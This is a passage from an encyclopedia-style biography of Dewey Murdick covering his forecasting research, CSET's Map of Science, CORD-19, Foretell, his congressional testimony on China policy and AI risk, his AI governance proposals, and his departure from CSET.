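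Accuracy on the older map also dropped sharply for forecasts from 2010 to 2012, and the authors couldn't explain why. They suspected that the cause was either how they had added later papers or faults in the old clustering algorithm. They also worried that Scopus might represent Chinese-language research poorly, which would be a serious gap for anyone studying AI. For sustainability and civics, they suggested that the news media and the internet might give earlier signs than citations do.

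They called the choice of indicators "perhaps the biggest flaw." Publication trends worked well, but the model had no indicators of why researchers stop joining a field or leave it, so it couldn't predict a decline. More basically, the method assumes that research is predictable. They proposed using it where past forecasts had scored well and using scenario planning elsewhere.

### What later work found

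Klavans and Boyack continued the work under contract to CSET, without Murdick as an author. Their follow-up in *Quantitative Science Studies* tested 81 indicators on 20,747 clusters and made three- and four-year forecasts from 2016, according to *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022). Murdick and Klavans report that the follow-up met the FUSE benchmarks in most fields, and that better clusters helped more than better indicators.

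The 2020 paper also made ten AI forecasts that nobody could check yet. Using data through 2018, it predicted exceptional growth in clusters on image captioning, hate speech detection, word embeddings and other subjects. The first cluster on the list covered generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training one neural network to fool another. The authors said they looked forward to scoring the list once they had data through 2021. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, searched for the results and didn't find them.

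Gracia, who works for a company with its own trend detector, is otherwise fairly favorable to the paper. In his survey of the field, he found that only Klavans and Boyack's line of research scored its forecasts against an external threshold. His preprint proposes a stricter procedure, in which a forecaster fixes the date, the candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance, then seals the list with a digital fingerprint until the outcome is known. Gracia's own sealed forecasts won't come due until 2029 and 2030, so it's too early to tell whether his detector does any better.

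The 2018 list may be hard to score because clusters change over time. On a different map, Murdick and Klavans found that a 2018 cluster on using generative adversarial networks to edit images had broken up by 2021. Its successors dealt with video repair, biometric security, video compression and the internal workings of the networks. A count of papers in the original cluster could therefore stop growing while the research spread to other clusters.

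Their 2026 paper treats this kind of breakup as a useful sign that the frontier is moving. It groups papers that cite the same earlier work and redraws the map for different periods. It also predicts citations per paper instead of exceptional growth. The model explains 67% of the variation between clusters on the 2018 map and 73% on the 2021 map. They consider this enough to compare broad areas but not to predict individual breakthroughs.

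### The Map of Science

CSET turned the clustering into a public tool, the Map of Science, in October 2021, when Murdick was already running the center. CSET's data team maintains the Map, and team member Autumn Toney wrote the reports that introduced it that summer. At launch, the Map drew on more than 260 million documents and showed about 123,000 clusters as dots, placing clusters that cite each other close together, according to CSET. Users could filter clusters by subject, leading country, share of AI papers and 14 other features, including a forecast of "extreme growth".

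That forecast came from *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), which Ilya Rahkovsky wrote with Toney, Boyack, Klavans and Murdick. The paper adapted the 2020 method to CSET's own data and predicted extreme growth in 161 of 600 AI clusters. Those 161 clusters contained 39% of the US articles in the AI clusters, 36% of the Chinese articles and 29% of the European Union's. But China had more articles in them than the United States, about 127,000 compared with 72,000.

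The forecasts did badly in use. The Map now belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that publishes free data tools. The Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the first model flagged went on to extreme growth, compared with the FUSE benchmark of 33%. In the data for a replacement model, a little under 9% of clusters were in the extreme growth group. If the base rate was similar for the old model, its forecasts were barely better than picking clusters at random. The data and clusters differed from those in the 2020 paper, so this doesn't overturn the paper's results, but it is the closest thing to a test of the approach in daily use.

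The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. The observatory reports "huge gains in predictive power", but the model is harder to explain. The team tested it on a fifth of the clusters, which were held back from training, but the training clusters came from the same years, 2015 to 2022. The test therefore doesn't show how well the model predicts when research changes after its training period. Forecasts from data through 2025 cover the years to 2028, so it will be some time before they can be checked against what happened.

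In 2025 the team began clustering papers by similar wording as well as by citations, because a citation alone could group unrelated subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* warns that the nearly 92,000 new clusters don't correspond to the old ones. The underlying collection has grown to over 287 million publications, according to the Observatory's *Documentation*.

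Coverage of China, by contrast, has narrowed. For the 2021 launch, CSET added dissertations and conference papers from a large Chinese database, which roughly doubled the number of Chinese publications. The current Map leaves out work available only in China-based journals, and CSET advises users in the documentation to be careful about drawing conclusions on Chinese research. This is probably the Map's most important gap, given that CSET studies technology and national security.

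### CORD-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gave Murdick's team a more urgent reason to make scientific papers readable by machines. In March 2020, at the request of the White House science office, a group of organizations released CORD-19, a free collection of research on COVID-19 and related coronaviruses. The Allen Institute for AI built and maintained it, and CSET helped coordinate the effort. Other partners included Microsoft, the National Library of Medicine and Murdick's former employer, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

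The collection started with about 29,000 papers and had more than a million when updates ended in June 2022. Several hundred thousand came with full text, which the Allen Institute had converted from PDFs and other formats into a structure that software could process. Murdick had argued for full text in FUSE ten years earlier. Publishers' licenses usually make it hard to get, but during the pandemic many publishers opened their coronavirus papers.

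Programmers used the collection to build search engines and tools that summarized findings. The data science site Kaggle ran a competition with questions about topics like transmission and risk factors. NIST used the collection to compare search engines, with human judges deciding which papers answered each query. These projects gave researchers better ways to find papers, though it is much harder to say whether any patient got better treatment as a result. Murdick co-wrote the paper describing the dataset with more than two dozen others, and the Allen Institute did most of the technical work.

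### Foretell

In 2020 CSET launched Foretell, a site for forecasting by people, which was the other half of Murdick's IARPA experience. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about technology and security, and the site combined their answers and scored them once the outcomes were known. Michael Page led the project and explained its method in a CSET paper that October, written with Catherine Aiken and Murdick.

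The method tries to solve a problem with the rules for usable forecasts that Murdick had set out at DHS. Questions precise enough to score are often too narrow to interest policymakers, who ask broader questions that can't be scored. The Foretell team broke each broad question into trends that would help answer it. For each trend, they chose a measure and asked the crowd to predict its value on a certain date.

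Suppose, as an invented example, that an official wants to know whether American and Chinese AI research are drifting apart. One relevant measure of collaboration is the share of American AI papers with a Chinese coauthor. Forecasters can estimate next year's figure, and anyone can later check the estimate. If they expect a sharper fall than past data would suggest, and similar changes in student visas and joint investments, the official has some evidence that the two countries are separating.

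The method is weakest when it uses the measurements to answer the broad question. Forecasters could predict every number correctly, but if the team had chosen the wrong numbers, accuracy scores would not reveal the mistake. Choosing and weighting the measures still takes expert judgment, although the method makes that judgment visible so that others can dispute it.

The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security at the University of Maryland took over the pilot from CSET in 2022 and renamed it INFER.

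### A national center for open sources

In September 2020, Murdick and three CSET colleagues, Tarun Chhabra, William Hannas and Anna Puglisi, proposed that the United States create a national center to analyze open-source information on science and technology. Open-source information is material that anyone can legally obtain, such as foreign papers, patents, company records and government plans.

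They argued that much of what the government needs to know about foreign technology is public, but often in languages that few American analysts read. Intelligence agencies tend to put secret sources first, and officials who fund research or control exports need analysis they can share with universities and companies. China has long had a large system for collecting foreign technical information, but the United States had no real equivalent. The federal staff whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed wanted more help keeping up with current technology.

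There are good reasons for doubt, however. Several intelligence agencies already have open-source units, so a new center could duplicate their work or compete with them for linguists. It might be cheaper to give the existing units more money and tell them to publish more. A center outside the intelligence agencies would also find it harder to learn what those agencies most need to know. And it couldn't guarantee access to the material, because foreign governments can restrict their databases and commercial publishers can refuse to let the center share what it buys.

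The last problem applies to CSET's own Map, which can't show Chinese journals missing from its sources. The proposal did not lead to a national center during Murdick's time at CSET.

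## Leading CSET from 2021 to 2025 and the change of director

Matheny left CSET in early 2021 to join the Biden administration as deputy director for national security at the White House science office and coordinator for technology at the National Security Council. Murdick took over as interim director, according to CSET's roundup of its press coverage that spring. By January 22, 2022, CSET's staff page listed him as director, and Catherine Aiken was running data science. His title was still "director" when he testified to the Senate that May, but it had become "executive director" by June 2023. CSET seems to regard the two roles as one continuous job, since a note on its *AI threats loom over cautious Congress* (2024) dates his time as executive director from 2021 to 2025.

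Murdick managed about 60 faculty and staff and handled the center's relations with government, industry and philanthropies. Reginald Brothers, who had run the DHS science directorate while Murdick worked there, was a distinguished fellow at the center. According to his OECD biography, Murdick was also an unpaid adviser to the OECD's network of AI experts and to a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

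CSET had no house view, so its researchers could disagree with one another in public. In an interview with CSET about taking over the center, Helen Toner said she respected how Murdick had "modeled" this. The lack of a house view also means that the positions Murdick took before Congress were his own, even when he drew on the center's research.

CSET's founding donor, Open Philanthropy, also paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Toner, who ran CSET's technical grants, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. A center with one dominant donor might come to share the donor's concerns. Murdick's testimony shows little sign of this. In 2023 he told senators that threats from superintelligent AI were "nebulous" and that the danger of chatbots helping to create pandemics might be exaggerated. But his statements can't show whether the money influenced which projects CSET chose.

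### Watching China's technology

On May 11, 2022, Murdick testified to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His testimony begins by describing a 2018 series of articles in which a Chinese state-run newspaper identified nearly three dozen technologies that depended on particular imports. They included high-strength steel for rocket engines, laser sensors for unmanned vehicles, and parts for chipmaking machines. The articles expressed fear that the United States and other powers could "strangle" China by cutting off the supply.

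The United States depended on China too. In 2019, China supplied 57.7% of US imports of malaria test kits and more than 90% of imports of key antibiotics and their derivatives. During the pandemic, American laboratories had trouble getting gloves and pipette tips.

Murdick told the senators that the government could help Americans innovate faster and work with allies to slow China down through export controls and sanctions. He supported both but warned that controls alone would not work over time, because China could get around them or invent substitutes, allies would have to coordinate, and American companies would have a reason to move abroad. He argued that the government therefore also had to take a less familiar step and monitor science and technology around the world.

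Murdick said that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analyzing open sources, and that he knew of no comparable system in the US government that could be scaled up. He wanted an independent body outside the intelligence agencies, similar to the national center he and his colleagues had proposed in 2020. Another witness, the China analyst James Mulvenon, agreed that the subject was well suited to open-source work, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022).

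The proposal called for hundreds of analysts, according to a FedScoop report that CSET summarized. Even 900 analysts would be outnumbered more than 60 to 1, so they would have to rely heavily on software such as CSET's Map of Science.

In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, de La Bruyère (2025) raised a more basic objection to the idea of running faster. She told another Senate committee in July 2025 that China is winning because it "isn't racing" at all, and that the United States can't recover by racing faster or smarter. If she is right, more research funding could produce inventions without improving the country's position. Her objection is weaker against Murdick's case for monitoring, because he had told the senators to compare the two countries on market share, talent and technical standards as well as research. An analyst who follows all of these is more likely to notice that China is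 pursuing a different strategy.

Later events partly supported his doubts about controls. The United States broadly restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the ban months later after the company lobbied against it. That September, China's internet regulator told technology companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip. CSET (2025) reported in its newsletter that Beijing might be confident in China's own chips or bargaining for better American ones. The first explanation would fit Murdick's warning that controls push China to innovate, while the second would mean that China still badly wanted the imports.

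Thirteen months after the hearing, Murdick told the House that its members and the Senate were still considering models for a monitoring body, including a proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis.

### The Policy Playbook

In June 2023, Murdick, Jack Corrigan and Melissa Flagg published a more general version of this argument in CSET's *The Policy Playbook*. The paper starts from the problem that experts and agencies specialize. Each group uses the tools it knows and sometimes undermines another's work. The National Science Foundation supports open research, for example, while the Department of Defense restricts some of the same research for security reasons.

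The paper groups technology policy under three goals: driving innovation, impeding adversaries, and promoting safe deployment that respects democratic values. It describes 15 "levers" that a government can use. Nine of them, such as immigration policy, export controls and procurement, act directly. The other six make the direct ones work better, and include international coalitions, information sharing and research.

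The paper is mainly about how the goals conflict. Governments let internet-connected devices spread through homes and offices with little regard for security, which helped innovation but left the devices open to attack. Export controls may slow an adversary but also make it harder to agree with that country on safety standards. Research partnerships produce new ideas for both sides.

A single policy lever can also have unintended effects. Tariffs on foreign goods protect domestic manufacturers, but if those manufacturers can't make enough at the right price, fewer people get the technology. The Biden administration faced this problem in June 2022, when it temporarily suspended duties on solar panels from four Southeast Asian countries to avoid delaying American solar projects. Domestic panel makers opposed the decision. Such effects can also be good for innovation, as when a 1956 antitrust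 settlement made AT&T license thousands of patents without royalties. Economists have credited the settlement with helping to create the commercial semiconductor industry.

The framework helps officials notice these tradeoffs but doesn't show them how to choose. For example, the authors think it makes sense for the United States to favor innovation, since most leading AI companies are American, and for the European Union to regulate, since it gains less from early deployment. This plausibly explains why each government acts as it does, but it doesn't settle how much safety either should give up. The authors acknowledge that officials would need much more analysis of each lever and how it interacts with the others.

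As a partial answer, they say officials should watch what each policy does and change course when the goals fall out of balance. BlueDot Narrated has since made an audio version of the paper, *The Policy Playbook*, for students on BlueDot's courses.

### Advice to the House

Murdick presented the same goals to the House Science Committee on June 22, 2023. Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, was on the same panel, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* for that hearing, Murdick asked whether anyone knew if the chip controls had slowed China down, since they might instead discourage American companies from developing the most advanced chips. He wanted the government to evaluate and adjust every such policy, but said it had no comprehensive way to do so.

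He also wanted people to learn when to trust AI. They could trust it too much, as drivers do when they follow their GPS into a lake, or too little, and miss large gains in productivity. He recommended AI education from kindergarten through high school, a bigger role for community colleges, credit for AI certificates in federal hiring, and easier immigration for skilled workers. China had awarded 1.6 million undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2019, compared with 412,000 in the United States.

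On regulation, Murdick pointed out that companies often release software without thorough testing and use license agreements to avoid responsibility when it fails. Clinical trials are near the opposite extreme. He said the United States was at one extreme and had to change, but he didn't say how far AI should move toward the clinical trial model. A new agency might help by checking how existing agencies use and oversee AI, taking the first reports of problems, and covering areas that no regulator handles. But he asked how Congress would pay for it, how long it would take, and how to stop large companies from capturing it.

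One of Murdick's judgments about China has not held up. He told the House that China didn't appear to treat deploying large language models as a high priority, because the Communist Party would worry about politically sensitive output, and he repeated the point to the Senate in September. By late 2025, according to CSET's summaries of articles that quoted Toner, the *Wall Street Journal* was covering China's accelerated push to compete in generative AI, and NBC News had reported on Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence. Murdick was probably right that the party wanted to control what the models produced, but this didn't stop Chinese companies from building them.

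The mistake weakens his argument to Congress that fear of Chinese AI should not deter it from overseeing the technology. That argument is easier to accept if China is mainly interested in surveillance. But he had other reasons for oversight, including protecting people's rights and giving the United States more influence over global rules.

### Chatbots and biological weapons

On September 19, 2023, Murdick testified to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee about how to rank threats from new technology. *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* suggests that officials first ask which current or near-future technologies would have the largest effects. It then suggests checking whether the government already has the plans and legal powers to respond, and whether it would know when to change them.

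By this test, AI that helps criminals write phishing messages deserved immediate attention. Quantum computers that can break modern encryption might be decades away, but he wanted the government to keep replacing vulnerable encryption because some government messages have to stay secret for a long time.

His most disputed ranking concerned biology. A recent preprint had described an exercise at MIT in which chatbots gave non-experts information relevant to causing a pandemic. Murdick thought coverage of it might exaggerate the threat, because people could already find protocols online, learn basic laboratory techniques on YouTube, and buy high-school kits for engineering bacteria. He considered chatbots "at this stage" a convenience that didn't give bad actors an important new ability. He was more worried about physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order didn't have to check whether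 customers were ordering dangerous sequences, because the 2010 federal guidelines were voluntary. He wanted Congress to make screening mandatory.

Jeff Alstott of RAND, who testified beside him, disagreed about the chatbots. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), he said existing AI could help people plan and carry out a biological attack that would cause a pandemic. He argued that information is one of the last barriers to such an attack because human cells can produce a virus, whereas a nuclear bomb requires fissile material as well as knowledge. RAND had not yet finished an experiment comparing teams that tried to plan an attack with and without AI.

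Murdick accepted that a chatbot brings information together in context, but he didn't say how much this would help, which is a weak point in his argument. A chatbot may contain the same facts as a published protocol, but it can also answer questions when a beginner gets stuck. He also limited his claim to chatbots "at this stage", which left open what more capable systems could do.

The two witnesses agreed on DNA screening, which Alstott also wanted to make compulsory. They disagreed on practical measures for AI models themselves. Alstott proposed that independent assessors check the most powerful models before and during training and again before release, and that the government be able to hold back a model that failed. Murdick preferred to begin with incident reports, outside audits and a review of existing legal powers. He thought a new agency might eventually be necessary but didn't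 want Congress to wait for one.

Senator Mitt Romney doubted that Congress could work out the details. He said he understood "about half" of the recommendations and would rather put one person or agency in charge and let them hire experts. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked about hardware that could run only safe AI. Murdick replied that nobody yet had a clear way to build it and that the idea needed basic research. In the meantime, the government could license people to use certain models, much as it licenses drivers, once they had learned when to trust the output. Licensing might reduce honest mistakes, but it would do little to stop a terrorist with a downloaded model, and the training could go out of date with each new release.

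### Spaceships, snakes and incident reports

That autumn, in CSET's *Exploring the Frontier of AI Safety and Governance*, Murdick used two metaphors to compare ways of governing the most advanced AI. The first treats a new model as a spacecraft leaving for an unknown world. Developers would register the model before or during training and report any new abilities they discovered. An independent auditor would step in if an ability met certain risk criteria. This approach emphasizes learning. Murdick didn't want the rules to hinder open-source developers or leave the field to rich companies.

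The second treats a model as a garden that may contain venomous snakes. Inspectors run standard tests for known kinds of snake, such as help with money laundering, then search for unknown kinds. They raise the alarm only if they find a dangerous one. The developer might then have to change how it offers the model or withdraw it from the market.

The garden approach is harder to carry out. Murdick admitted that it wasn't clear how to search systematically for unknown risks or how to withdraw a model. Withdrawal is especially difficult for open-source models, because users may already have copies. As Alstott had told the Senate, nobody can really stop a model from spreading once a developer publishes all of it online. That is a good reason to search for risks before release, but Murdick's post allows much of the searching to happen afterward.

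Metaphors can also decide an argument before anyone has examined the evidence. For example, space exploration sounds worthwhile and a garden with snakes in it does not. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* catalogs 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially affected internet policy. It warns against using analogies without reflection, though it doesn't oppose them altogether. Murdick reduced this risk somewhat by using two metaphors that point in different directions, and he suggested that governments could combine them.

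Both approaches depend on learning from experience, and he thought incident reports were one way to do that. Daniels and Murdick developed the idea in *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* (July 2024), arguing that regulators should start with the problems AI is already causing. Collecting reports would show which harms are common, and setting up the system would give agencies practice for harder problems later.

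Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary, and members of the public could submit their own. The system could begin by covering deaths, major property damage and harm to children. Military and intelligence incidents would stay out of the public system. If reports showed that a type of product often failed after updates, regulators could require companies to test it again, much as the Food and Drug Administration keeps evaluating high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

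Daniels and Murdick divided harms by the strength of the evidence for them. Some have already happened. Probable harms come from known risks in systems already in use, and implied harms from new weaknesses that studies could reveal in those systems. The rest are speculative, including human extinction. Incident reports are most useful for harms that have already happened and least useful for speculative ones. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, a reporting system that waits for incidents will prompt action too late to prevent it. Daniels and Murdick therefore also called for better ways to test models and for horizon scanning.

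The reports would also need a base rate, which Murdick had also required for forecasts at DHS. Suppose one medical chatbot produces 200 harmful answers and another produces 20. If the first answered 100 times as many questions, its rate of harm is only a tenth of the second's. Regulators would have to collect figures on use as well as harm, and companies may not want to share them.

The brief also recommended applying existing laws to AI where possible, because that is faster than writing new ones. But the Supreme Court had just ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court. Murdick and Daniels responded in *Fortune* with a call for "nimble, forward-thinking policies", according to CSET. After the ruling, Congress would have to make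 more of those policies itself.

CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* compared five proposals for governing AI from industry, academia, civil society, and federal and state government, before policymakers had settled on an approach. Most of the proposals emphasized skilled staff and formal risk-management processes, but they differed on which techniques reduce harm most effectively.

### Toner takes over

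Toner became interim executive director on September 2, 2025. CSET (2025) credited Murdick with making the center a trusted voice in technology policy but gave no reason for his departure. Its newsletter says he led the organization for "nearly five years", though counting from the spring of 2021, his tenure was closer to four and a half.

Toner had helped found CSET in 2019 and was its director of strategy and foundational research grants. She had studied chemical engineering and security studies, and had lived in Beijing while researching Chinese AI for an Oxford center. She promised to keep CSET's mission and its work on China, the workforce and national security. She also thought the research could change. Analysts used to have to choose between concrete work on basic AI and abstract speculation about advanced systems, but could now often do concrete work on fairly advanced ones.

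She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. On June 4 she announced that the appointment was permanent, and by August CSET's website listed her as executive director.

Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice in the School of Foreign Service and a senior fellow. He works with Red House and the Center for New Designs in Learning and Scholarship, two university groups that work on new approaches to teaching. According to Georgetown's biography, he leads research into how students can work with AI without losing critical thinking, attention or a sense of meaning. He is also developing forms of lifelong learning meant to improve cost, quality and access together.

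The work continues his 2023 argument that people have to learn when to rely on AI, but success is harder to judge in education. A correct answer from a chatbot may be all a worker needs to finish a job, but a student who gets one may have skipped the part of the exercise that was supposed to teach something. Researchers would also need to test what students can do later without the tool.

Murdick still does forecasting research. In 2026, after leaving CSET, he published a paper with Klavans on how clusters of scientific papers break up and re-form.
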